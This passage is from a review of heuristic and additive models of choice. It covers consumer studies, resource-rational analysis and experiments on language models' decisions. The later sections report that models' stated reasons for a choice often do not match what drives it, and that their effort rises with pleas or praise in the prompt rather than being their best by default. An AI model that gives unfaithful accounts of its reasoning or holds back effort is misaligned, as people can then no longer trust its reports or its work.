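J(S) = min over i in S of [ J(S without i) + c(S without i, i) ]

Here c counts the pairs of phones that aspect i puts in the wrong order when it comes right after the other aspects in S. This method, called dynamic programming, checks only 2^16, or 65,536, sets of aspects and took 1.85 seconds per student.

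This family of rules can reproduce fewer than one in 10^17 of the possible rankings of 32 phones, so choosing the best order from so many does not guarantee overfitting. In the first task, the rules matched the order of 95.5% of pairs, compared with 96.9% for an additive model estimated by linear programming and 87.1% for one estimated by a hierarchical Bayesian method.

In the holdout task, the lexicographic rules ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly, and the better additive model, the Bayesian one, ordered 74.3% correctly. The gap was larger for the students' first choices in each set of four. The lexicographic rules predicted 59.7% of these correctly, and each additive model predicted 54.9%.

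Yee and colleagues also report that the lexicographic rules predicted at least as well as a compensatory model for more than half of the students. The compensatory model was additive, and no weight could be more than four times any other. This cap made the model truly compensatory, since reproducing a lexicographic order of even four aspects takes a weight ratio of eight to one, but it also made the model's predictions worse. Without the cap, the lexicographic rules predicted at least as well as the additive model for 49% of the students.

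### Ratings, rankings and ski jackets

Yee and colleagues then reanalysed an older study in which 201 people had rated how likely they were to buy each of 16 computers. The reanalysis used only the order of the ratings. This time the additive model predicted new pairs better, though the two models predicted first choices almost equally well.

The computer study differed from the smartphone study in both product and task, so it cannot show which difference helped the additive model. In 2009, researchers recruited 142 people around the University of Regensburg to do two tasks with the same 18 ski jackets. Each person ranked the jackets by repeatedly picking a favourite from those that remained, and rated them one at a time from 0 to 100. The researchers fitted each model to 16 jackets and predicted preferences in the pairs that included either of the other two, repeating this for all 153 ways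 of leaving two out.

The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each model put in the wrong order.

| Products and task | Lexicographic rule | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, ranked or considered and ranked | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Computers, rated | 21.0 | 17.3 |
| Ski jackets, ranked | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| Ski jackets, rated | 20.3 | 15.2 |

The additive model predicted better in both ski-jacket comparisons, even though the researchers estimated its weights with ordinary regression rather than a stronger method. Its lead was about twice as large for ratings as for rankings. This makes sense because people can rank jackets by comparing them feature by feature, but rating jackets one at a time requires an overall judgment of each.

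The lexicographic rule still predicted better for 50 of the 142 people when they ranked the jackets and for 36 when they rated them. Only 16 people were in both groups, and chance would have produced about 13, so there is little sign that these people had a lasting habit of deciding lexicographically. The researchers had also expected the rule to do better for the 27 active ski instructors, who should know which features matter most, but found no significant difference.

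The jackets varied on only six features, and most people cared mainly about price and waterproofing. Trading off two features is easy, which may explain why the additive model did better here than with the smartphones. The number of features did not vary within the study, so this explanation remains a guess.

In the smartphone experiment, the lexicographic rule predicted better than the capped additive model for 62% of the students who ranked all 32 phones. Among those who first picked a consideration set, it did so for only 50%, and the average difference between the models was not significant. This fits poorly with the idea that people use simple rules mainly for screening. However, a full ranking gave the researchers 496 ordered pairs per student for estimating the models, compared with an average of 183 from a consideration set and its ranking, so the lexicographic estimates may have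 been worse in the second group. Cutting the number of phones from 32 to 16 in the consideration task made no significant difference to which model did better.

The additive model predicts better when people rate products, but the lexicographic rule does as well or slightly better when they rank many products side by side. All these comparisons used one model for the whole decision. A shopper who screens products by a simple rule and then weighs up the rest would fit neither model well.

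### Why predict consideration separately?

Two products can each have 10% of a market for different reasons. Perhaps all shoppers consider the first and 10% buy it, while 20% consider the second and half of those buy it. A campaign that doubles the number of people who consider the second product could double its sales, if the new shoppers like it as much as the old ones do. The same campaign would do nothing for the first, which needs a lower price or a better design to sell more. A researcher who models only final choices can easily mistake low awareness for dislike.

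Governments and online shops both steer people towards certain options. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* gives the examples of enrolling people in cheaper insurance plans by default and filling online shopping carts with things they might like. In both cases, whether this helps depends on what people would choose if they considered the option, which researchers can estimate only by separating what people prefer from what they consider.

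Manufacturers also want to know which features make shoppers reject a product. In the smartphone study, a price of $499 was among the three aspects that mattered first for 49% of the students, who used it to eliminate phones. "Flip" was among the first three for 32% and "small" for 29%, both as reasons to accept a phone. Brand and carrier came up much less often.

A small consideration set is not in itself evidence of a heuristic. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) lists other causes that economists have proposed, including imperfect information, persuasion by sellers and search costs. A shopper may also never consider a phone because the shop didn't stock it, which involves no screening rule.

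Some recent work estimates preferences without modelling how people form their consideration sets. The full statistical approach treats the consideration set as unknown and averages over every possible subset, but 30 products have more than a billion subsets. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) instead uses the options a person has chosen in the past, which can work whatever process produced the consideration set. In a logit model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, so a researcher can estimate preferences from a smaller set if the person considered everything in it. This is useful for studying preferences between familiar routes to work, for example, but it doesn't predict when someone will start considering a new one.

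Other models explain choices entirely by which products shoppers consider. *Logic-Logit* (2026), which presents a choice model based on logical rules, describes a 2023 model by Akchen and Mitrofanov that consists only of a probability for each possible consideration set. Neither this model nor the use of past choices tests whether shoppers follow a particular heuristic.

### Choosing a rule by its costs

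Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, combine the two sides by treating the screening rule itself as something the shopper chooses for its utility. They fit their model to the consideration sets of car buyers. With J cars on the market, a rule that leaves the set c has the value

v = λ(J − |c|) − (E[u(all)] − E[u(c)])

The first part is the thinking the shopper saves, at λ per car removed. The second is the expected utility lost because one of those cars might have been the best choice. The expected utility of a set is ln Σ exp(V). If four cars look equally good, a rule that removes two of them loses ln 4 − ln 2, or about .69, so it is worth using when λ is above .35. If the two removed cars each look worse than the others by 2 units of utility, the loss is .13 and the rule is worth using when λ is above .06.

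This also keeps the number of possibilities down. Seven features allow 128 conjunctive rules if each feature is either in the rule or not, whereas 32 cars have 4.3 billion possible consideration sets. Bell and colleagues criticize the GPS study's method as hard to interpret, though it predicts well. A short bundle of features is easy enough to read, but it doesn't show how much mental effort the shopper spends or why one rule appeals more than another.

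Their own model has a different weakness. It gives each shopper a separate, partly random cutoff for every feature of every car, so the same person may demand better fuel economy from one car than from another. They acknowledge that any rule can then produce any consideration set if the cutoffs are extreme enough. A good fit to known consideration sets is therefore weak evidence that car buyers choose their rules as the model describes, and the model needs to be tested on sets not used to estimate it.

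## Deriving heuristics from the cost of thinking

Bell and colleagues explained a car buyer's screening rule by weighing the thinking it saves against the good cars it may exclude. The theory of resource rationality applies the same reasoning to decision strategies in general. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the resource-rationality of a strategy h in an environment E as its net benefit:

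RR(h, E) = expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of using h

Thinking takes time and mental effort. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) presents human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. If this view is right, a good heuristic is itself the solution to an optimization problem, so heuristics and optimization models need not be rivals.

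### What one more cell is worth

In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022), Krueger, Callaway and colleagues derived the best strategies for one task and compared them with what people did. They published a revised version in 2024 as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*. Participants saw a table with six gambles as columns and four possible outcomes as rows. They knew each outcome's probability, but had to click a cell to see what that gamble would pay if that outcome occurred. Most participants paid a fee for every click, and they could stop and bet at any time.

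Krueger and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. The situation is what the person currently believes about the gambles. At each step, the person can either open a cell or stop and take the gamble that looks best. A strategy is a rule that picks the next action based on the current beliefs.

The payoffs came from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. A closed cell therefore counts as 0, and the estimated value μ of a gamble is the sum of p × payoff over its open cells. The value of opening one more cell before betting is

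VOC = E[highest μ after opening it] − highest μ now − λ

where λ is the cost of a click. Opening a cell can improve the decision only if it might change which gamble the person takes.

Suppose that σ is 75, a click costs 4 points, and the outcomes have probabilities of .6, .2, .1 and .1. All the cells are closed, so every gamble has an estimate of 0. Opening a cell in the .6 row will change that gamble's estimate to .6 times the payoff, and this new estimate has a standard deviation of 45. If the payoff is positive, the person can take this gamble, and if it is negative, they can take another one with an estimate of 0. The expected improvement is 45/√(2π), or about 18 points, so the click has a net value of 14. The net value is only 2 points for a cell in the .2 row and −1 for a cell in a .1 row.

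If the first cell shows a payoff of 100, that gamble's estimate rises to 60. Opening the same row for a second gamble would improve the decision by only 1.9 points on average. This is less than the fee, so the person should stop and bet. If the first cell shows 20, opening the next one is worth 12.6 points before the fee, so the person should open it. The table shows how the fee changes the payoff at which another cell in the .6 row is no longer worth opening.

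| Fee per click | Net value of the first cell | Stop opening the row at a payoff of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 121 |
| 2 | 16 | 98 |
| 4 | 14 | 72 |
| 8 | 10 | 43 |

These calculations cover only the next click, so they can undervalue a cell that is useful only in combination with others. Krueger and colleagues therefore blended the one-click value with two others, the value of knowing everything about the gamble in question and the value of knowing everything about all six. For each version of the task, a learning algorithm tested 500 blends, each on 10,000 simulated decisions, and kept the most profitable one. The resulting strategy may be only approximately optimal.

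### The rules in the optimal solution

The task had 50 versions, combining two levels of σ (75 and 150), five fees (0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points) and five degrees of inequality between the probabilities. Krueger and colleagues sorted the optimal solution's clicks by pattern and found four groups.

| Strategy | Cells opened |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | all six in the most likely row |
| Satisficing take-the-best | cells in the most likely row, until one payoff is high enough |
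| Extended satisficing take-the-best | some or all of the most likely row, then less likely rows for promising gambles |
| Weighted additive rule | nearly all 24 |

Psychologists already knew take-the-best and the weighted additive rule, but not the two satisficing versions. The list does not include the priority heuristic, which would require opening the whole table here because a gamble's minimum payoff is unknown until all four of its cells are open.

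In each version of the task, the optimal solution is a single policy, and the pattern it produces depends partly on luck. The four patterns therefore do not require four separate mental rules. Someone who stops at the first payoff above 72 will find none in the first five cells about 40% of the time. If they then open the sixth and look at no other row, a researcher will count the trial as take-the-best. This resembles Newell's proposal that one process with an adjustable threshold could replace a toolbox of heuristics.

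### How closely people followed

Krueger and colleagues divided 2,368 people among the same 50 versions, about 47 per version, and each person made 20 bets. Their behavior fell into the same four patterns and a fifth, betting without opening any cell.

| Change in the task | Optimal solution | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes (larger σ) | less satisficing take-the-best, more of the extended version | same directions |
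| One outcome much more likely | more take-the-best | more take-the-best |
| Similar probabilities | mostly the extended version | often bet without looking |
| Free clicks | mostly the weighted additive rule | often the extended version instead |
| Fee rises from 1 to 8 | more satisficing take-the-best, less of the other two lookup rules | same directions |

Most of the predicted directions were right, but the predicted sizes of the effects fit less well. Doubling both the stakes (σ) and the fee leaves the optimal number of clicks unchanged, so doubling the stakes alone should have the same effect as halving the fee. Doubling the stakes raised the number of clicks by only .11 standard deviations, whereas each halving of the fee, from 8 down to 1, raised it by .25 to .32. This comparison is rough, because the figure for stakes includes people whose clicks were free, and the stakes should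 hardly affect their behavior.

The weak response to stakes is clearer in an earlier experiment, reported in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, 2017). In that experiment, 200 people chose among seven gambles in each game. The largest possible payoff was 25 cents in half of the games and $9.99 in the other half. The table shows how often people should have used take-the-best and how often they did.

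| Games | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, one likely outcome | 100% | 45% |
| Low stakes, similar probabilities | 20% | 11% |
| High stakes, one likely outcome | 0% | 39% |
| High stakes, similar probabilities | 0% | 6% |

People responded strongly to the probabilities and only slightly to the stakes. The model opened about 20 more cells when the stakes were high, but people opened only 3.4 more. Lieder and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a concave utility function, under which $9.99 is worth less than 40 times as much as 25 cents.

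In the larger experiment, people opened 3.8 fewer cells than the optimal solution on average and earned 57% as many points. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the performance gap to people using a different strategy from the model's on a given trial. More than half of that 63% came from people betting without opening any cells when opening some would have been worthwhile. People used what they saw quite well, choosing the best gamble given the open cells 90% of the time.

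The theory was much better at predicting how often groups would use each strategy than at predicting which one a person would use on a particular trial. For the four shared strategies, agreement between people and the model was .16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is low, even considering that an optimal person would score below 1 because the strategy can depend on which of several equally promising cells comes first.

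### Choosing among existing rules

People may already have several rules and need only choose between them, rather than build a strategy for each task. Lieder and Griffiths treat this choice as "rational metareasoning", or reasoning about how to reason, in *When to use which heuristic* (2015), and they developed the theory in a 2017 article. In their theory, a person learns to predict from a problem's features how well each rule will do and how long it will take, then uses the rule with the best balance of the two.

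This differs from strategy selection learning, in which each rule has one running score for all problems. Suppose someone alternates between two kinds of table from the Krueger experiment, with σ at 150 and a fee of 1 point. In one kind, a single outcome has a probability of .85 and the others .05 each. In the other, all four outcomes have a probability of .25. The expected earnings after fees are:

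| Strategy | One outcome at .85 | All outcomes at .25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best (6 cells) | 156 | 42 | 99 |
| Weighted additive (24 cells) | 138 | 71 | 105 |
| Switch according to the probabilities | 156 | 71 | 113 |

Someone who keeps one score per rule will gradually come to use the weighted additive rule for every table and earn about 105, while someone who also learns from the probabilities will switch rules from one table to the next and earn 113. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that both theories explain how people adapt when all problems are alike, but only metareasoning explains how they switch rules when the problems differ.

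Choosing among more rules may itself take more mental effort. Georgalos and Nabil (2023) found that people used smaller toolboxes of heuristics as tasks became more complex.

### Limits on complexity

Another way to derive heuristics is to limit how complicated a strategy can be, rather than charge for each piece of information. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, let a model with limited computational resources practise on many problems from the same environment, so that it learned how to learn there. The strategy it arrived at depended on what it knew about the cues:

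| What the model knows | Strategy it learns |
|---|---|
| The cues' order of importance | decide by the most important cue |
| That every cue points in the positive direction | weight all cues equally |
| Neither | give each cue its own weight |

A learner who knows the order of the cues can put one first without further study, but needs experience to find out how much weight the others deserve, so relying on the first cue is easiest. A learner who knows only the directions of the cues has no reason at first to favour any of them, and storing different weights uses up capacity, so equal weighting is easiest. Very strong priors produce the same two heuristics in regression, but here they come from limited resources.

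Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in three experiments in which people chose between two options with continuous cues. They report that the vast majority of participants used a heuristic when it was the best strategy for someone with limited resources. The theory could explain some of the disagreement between older experiments. In Newell and Shanks's experiments, for example, take-the-best was more common among people who received a hint about the order of the cues, though the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

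Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, put a simple strategy and a complex one in the same agent. They trained two neural networks together to maximize

E[reward] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

The first penalty, L(π₀), is the complexity of a default policy, and the second is how far the agent's actual policy π departs from that default. In a simulated navigation task, the default network learned to ignore the instruction about where to go and head for the most frequent destination. The other network overrode this default when the instruction named a different place.

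The formula also implies when the agent should override its default. Suppose the default picks A over B 90% of the time in a single choice. If the second penalty is measured in natural logarithms, the agent becomes more likely to choose B than A only when B's reward exceeds A's by more than λ ln 9, or about 2.2λ. Moskovitz and colleagues apply the same model to judgment, where the default corresponds to fast heuristics and the override to fuller reasoning.

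In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) derives take-the-best from active inference, a theory in which agents act to minimize expected free energy. The agent is unsure how reliable its evidence is. Bogdan proves that if very high or very low reliability is likely enough, the agent should stop after a limited number of cues, and that under a further condition it makes the same choices as take-the-best. The result also depends on the objective penalizing the agent for committing to a view of its own reliability as it adds cues.

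Bogdan tested the idea on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26) on forecasts, dilemmas and other questions with deep uncertainty, but did not cause a similar drop on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in two leading ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. These results support the prediction that extra reasoning can lower accuracy, but they do not show that the models used take-the-best, since a step of written reasoning need not correspond to a cue.

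### Can a suitable cost justify any rule?

Critics of resource rationality object that a theorist can choose the costs after seeing the behavior and so make almost any rule optimal. Suppose clicks cost 4 points and a participant stops at the first payoff above 43 instead of 72. A hidden mental cost of another 4 points per click would make this optimal. In the 2017 experiment, participants paid no fee for clicking, and Lieder and colleagues set the cost of a click at 3 cents because this roughly reproduced the average number of cells people opened. Matching that average was therefore no evidence for the theory, and they listed the fitted cost as a limitation of the study.

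Defenders reply that researchers can manipulate costs, as Krueger and colleagues did by charging for clicks, or measure them independently. Pupil size is one possible measure of effort. In an experiment with risky choices, larger pupil responses predicted that people would later avoid the more demanding problems.

A researcher can test an estimated hidden cost by changing the fee. If the fee falls to 1 point, the participant with the extra cost of 4 points should stop at a payoff of about 63, rather than the 121 that would be right without the hidden cost. If this person still stops at 43, the hidden cost does not explain the behavior. A cost that is the same for every click also cannot justify opening the least likely row first.

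Krueger and colleagues added a hidden cost to their model. At 2.1 points per click, the model opened as many cells as people did, but this accounted for only 23% of the performance gap, and agreement on individual trials fell from .16 to .11. The extra parameter made the theory fit the number of clicks but not people's strategies, so the theory could still be refuted in this experiment.

The objection is stronger when someone uses the theory to judge whether people are rational. Opening so few cells is a mistake if the fee is all that a click takes, but not if each click also takes effort worth 2.1 points. The conclusion that people tend to collect too little information appears in the 2022 abstract but not in the 2024 one.

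### Harder than the bet itself

Finding the best strategy can take far more work than making the decision. For each version of the table, the algorithm simulated five million bets to approximate the best way of placing one. A person who had to find the best strategy before betting would also have to decide how long to spend looking for it, and then how long to spend on that decision. Todd and Gigerenzer raised a similar objection to the idea that people stop searching at the optimal moment.

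Krueger and colleagues accept that perfect resource rationality is almost certainly unattainable. They suggest that people slowly acquire a limited set of general heuristics, through learning or evolution, rather than computing new ones for each decision. This is a reasonable answer to the regress, but it makes the predictions less certain. Someone facing an unfamiliar table will use the best heuristic they already have, which may not be the best one for that table. The theory then needs an account of what that person has already learned.

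They also present the framework as a standard for how people ought to decide in this task, not a description of how they do decide. It can explain why a heuristic is worth using, and it removes the supposed conflict between using heuristics and being rational. But it does not establish which model will best predict someone's next choice.

### A contest with cumulative prospect theory

Bolenz and Pachur (2024) compared the two approaches on the same choices in *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults in risky choice*. They reanalysed data from 60 younger and 62 older adults, who had each faced 105 problems, mostly choices between two gambles. In the resource-rational model, each person has a toolbox drawn from eleven strategies, including the priority heuristic and the weighted additive rule. For each problem, the person selects the strategy from their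 toolbox that best balances expected payoff against the number of mental operations. Bolenz and Pachur used each person's choices to estimate their toolbox, the weight they gave to mental operations and their error rate.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) fitted the choices better. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to the option a person chose, calculated from the published log-likelihoods. A coin toss would give .50.

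| Group | Resource-rational selection | CPT |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | .57 | .62 |
| Older adults | .57 | .57 |
| Everyone | .57 | .59 |

Bolenz and Pachur scored both models on the same choices used to estimate them, so the comparison measured fit rather than prediction. They did not correct for complexity because the free parameters in a personal toolbox are hard to count. Testing the models on held-out choices could change the result in either direction. In an earlier cross-validated test, a model with personal toolboxes and rational selection predicted choices better than any single strategy and better than previous toolbox models.

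The older adults scored lower than the younger adults on tests of fluid cognitive ability, but their estimated strategies required about as many mental operations (15.4 on average, against 15.3). They also gave no more weight to mental effort. One might have expected from the theory that people with fewer cognitive resources would use less demanding strategies. The older adults did rely more on strategies that favour large prizes, such as choosing the gamble with the highest possible outcome. Bolenz and Pachur think this may reflect a difference in motivation.

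## Language models choosing between options

When people ignore information, they save the effort of looking it up. A language model processes the whole description of both options before it answers, so it saves little by ignoring any of it. It could still choose by a short rule, since it learned from text that people wrote. Researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations and collect far more data than they could from one person. But the model usually receives all the information at once, so researchers can compare rules only by the choices those rules predict.

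Most of these studies fit a utility model without comparing it to a heuristic. But in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested two simple rules and a fitted model on the same held-out choices.

### Drugs, policies and software

In each problem, a language model chose between two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so neither dominated. In one problem, for example, two drugs differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years. Other problems were about public policies and software.

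Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with little or no reasoning before the answer and then with more. They used 400 problems for training and 100 for testing in each subject. They showed every problem in four versions, using two orders of the attributes and swapping which option was called A, and collected three replies to each version.

For each language model, setting and subject, they fitted a weighted additive rule to the training choices:

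ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

p is the probability of choosing A, and dᵢ is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute i, from −2 to 2. The βᵢ are the weights, and β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option is called A. The two simple rules had no parameters to fit. One adds up the levels with equal weights, and the other, a form of tallying, counts the attributes on which each option is better. The table gives the percentage of test choices that each rule predicted.

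| Rule | Drugs | Policies | Software | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 77.9 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Equal weights | 70.3 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Count of better attributes | 62.4 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.4 |

Ties explain much of why the simple rules did worse. If all levels are equally likely, the counting rule ties in 36% of problems and the equal-weight rule in 25%. Both rules picked A when tied, which is little better than guessing because each option appeared equally often as A. When there was no tie, the counting rule must have been right about 71% of the time and the equal-weight rule about 76%.

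Across the versions and repeats of a problem, two replies agreed only 73% of the time. A rule that always predicts the same option for a problem could therefore be right at most about 84% of the time, and the fitted weights came close to that limit.

### The missing lexicographic rule

Freedman and Toni fitted the weighted rule to 4,800 replies per language model, setting and subject, but did not fit its rivals to any. The weighted rule had only five numbers to estimate and was unlikely to overfit, so it should beat equal weights whenever some attributes affect a language model's choices more than others. Take-the-best also assumes that some attributes matter more. A fairer rival would be a lexicographic rule with its order fitted to the same training choices. This would have been easy, since four attributes have only 24 possible orders, but they did not test such a rule.

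The paper's published weights give some idea of how well a lexicographic rule would have predicted the choices. When Qwen3-14B chose between policies without reasoning, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance and safety 22% each, and ease of implementation 16%. Weights can reproduce a lexicographic rule in these problems only if a one-level difference on the first attribute outweighs two-level differences on all the others combined. Weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1, for example, would do this, and would give effectiveness 68% of the total. The table shows what each rule predicts for three possible problems.

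| A is better on | B is better on | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Count | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| effectiveness, by 1 | compliance and ease, by 1 each | A | B | B | A |
| effectiveness, by 1 | compliance, by 2 | B | B | tie | A |
| effectiveness, by 2 | compliance and safety, by 1 each | A | tie | B | A |

If all levels are equally likely, a lexicographic rule that follows the order of the fitted weights makes the same prediction as those weights in about 81% of problems. The equal-weight rule agrees with them in about 79%, counting each tie as half. The lexicographic rule would therefore probably have predicted this language model's choices about as well as equal weights did, and less well than the fitted weights, which predicted 88.7% correctly.

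This estimate covers one language model, one subject and one fixed order. If Qwen3 started from effectiveness in some replies and from safety in others, the fitted weights would average over the two orders and obscure the rule. Freedman and Toni also fitted a table with a separate choice probability for each pattern of differences, which could in principle detect a non-additive rule. It predicted 80.6% of choices, hardly more than the weights did. But the 400 training problems gave, on average, fewer than two examples of each of the 464 possible patterns, even counting each problem both ways round, so the table had to rely heavily on an additive rule.

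When a language model names one attribute as the reason for its choice, that is poor evidence that it decided on one attribute alone. Each reply gave the choice and then the most important attribute, which matched the attribute with the largest contribution in the fitted rule only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the fitted rule's attribute changed 59% of the choices, while removing the stated one changed 36%.

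### One ranking for hundreds of outcomes

A utility model can also do without attributes and simply give each outcome its own value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, in both orders, and pooled the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ:

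P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If μ is 1 higher for x than for y and both standard deviations are 1, the probability of choosing x is .76. If both standard deviations are .5, the probability is .92.

Such a model can work only if the preferences form a reasonably consistent ranking. Random answers produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rarer in larger language models, and the largest ones produced them less than 1% of the time.

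*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested the same kind of utility model on held-out pairs. It covered seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four sets of outcomes. Three sets were about saving the lives of members of particular religions, nationalities or animal species, and the fourth contained policy proposals. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and none of the 28 fits scored below 88.9%.

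This is not directly comparable with the 80.4% in Freedman and Toni's study. Zhou and Ackerman's model predicted choices between new pairs of outcomes after estimating each outcome's value from other pairs, whereas Freedman and Toni's estimated the values of new options from their attributes.

The 94.4% also isn't evidence against heuristics. Suppose a language model always saves the larger number of lives and chooses by nationality only when the numbers are equal. This rule is lexicographic, but it ranks all outcomes without cycles, so a utility model could predict its choices perfectly. The priority heuristic can produce cycles only because it treats small differences as equal.

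### A preferred outcome as the prize

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the language models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version that outcome came from the top third of the language model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

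The entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The judges could detect better work. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt added a plea for maximum effort, and 61.2% of the time when it called the writer "world-class" instead of "skilled". When the prize went to a harmful cause, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against those with no stated prize, so the text about consequences could affect the writing.

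In the test of the plea for effort, both prompts offered funding for care at a children's hospital, but the entries were better when the prompt included the plea. The language models had therefore not been doing their best for the prize alone. This counts against one possible defence of the utility model, which is that language models lose nothing by trying harder. If that were so, a maximizer would write its best essay for any prize it valued at all, and a better prize would make no difference.

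Zhou and Ackerman's two results can both be true because they concern different behavior. The fitted utilities summarize a language model's answers to questions like "which of these would you prefer?" and predict further answers very well. The fitting does not require the same values to affect how the model writes a translation. The utilities are a good as-if model of the choices, but they failed this transfer test, much as cumulative prospect theory did with parameters borrowed from other experiments.

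### Gambles, with and without reasoning

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles. They used three basic pairs of gambles and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead.

The language models fell into two groups. Among the best-known models, those trained to reason before answering mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and their choices correlated between .86 and 1.00 with those of an expected-payoff maximizer. The conversational models' choices correlated below .50 with the maximizer's and changed with the order and framing of the gambles. Neither group chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices correlated .42 with people's.

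Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory with four free parameters. One is for attitude to risk, one is for probability weighting, and two are for how consistently the chooser takes the better option among gains and among losses. The table gives the correlation between the fitted model's predictions and held-out choices.

| Chooser | Stated probabilities | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
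| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1.00 | .98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | .98 | .98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | .96 | .94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .87 | .58 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | .77 | .45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .71 | .55 |
| GPT-4.1 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .79 | .53 |

The near-perfect scores for reasoning models are weak evidence for prospect theory, because expected value predicts much the same choices with no free parameters. The conversational models would be a better test of a heuristic, but Ge and colleagues did not include a heuristic in their comparison.

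They warn against reading much into the fitted parameters. With stated probabilities, people's risk parameter was .87 (close to neutral) under one version of the theory and .04 (extreme risk aversion) under another, yet both versions predicted about equally well.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, concluded that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. Payne gave five older models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4) stories with a safe, a medium and a risky option, all with the same expected value. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the risky option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level, as prospect theory would suggest. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers and nearly vanished in one about a business merger. It disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and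 o3 the problems in purely mathematical form.

This is weak evidence for prospect theory, which does not predict that the effect will reverse between careers and sport. The two versions of the game also differ in more than framing. When the score is level, a sure half-point advantage may be enough to win, so a coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe. Payne did not fit any model or predict held-out choices.

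*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. In one task, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bets part of their points. The language models nearly always chose the more common colour. People bet more as the odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points whether the split was six to four or nine to one.

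A player who follows the rule "pick the more common colour and bet nearly everything" doesn't need to work out the odds. Someone who maximizes expected points would also bet as much as possible whenever one colour is more likely, so the heuristic and the optimization model predict almost the same behaviour in this task.

### Twelve attitudes to investment risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve language models choose between investments without reasoning first. Each investment had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They fitted the utility function

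V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means risk aversion. Every language model had a positive β, ranging from about .003 for two versions of Qwen 3 to .011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one investment returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With a β of .003, the first scores 6.6 and the second 7.9, so the utility function predicts that the model will choose the second. With a β of .011, the scores are 2.9 and −3.1, so it predicts that the model will choose the first.

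For the seven language models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read directly, this function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly they favoured one option. These percentages measure how closely the function fits existing data, not how well it predicts new choices.

The rankings were also consistent. All twelve models favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk, and for eleven of them at least 95% of the tested triples were free of cycles. But Buchanan and Foster had first averaged the results for each pair over both orders of presentation, which removes any preference for a position. That preference was often very large. When both options were the same investment, GPT-4o put more than 99% of its probability on one of the two labels.

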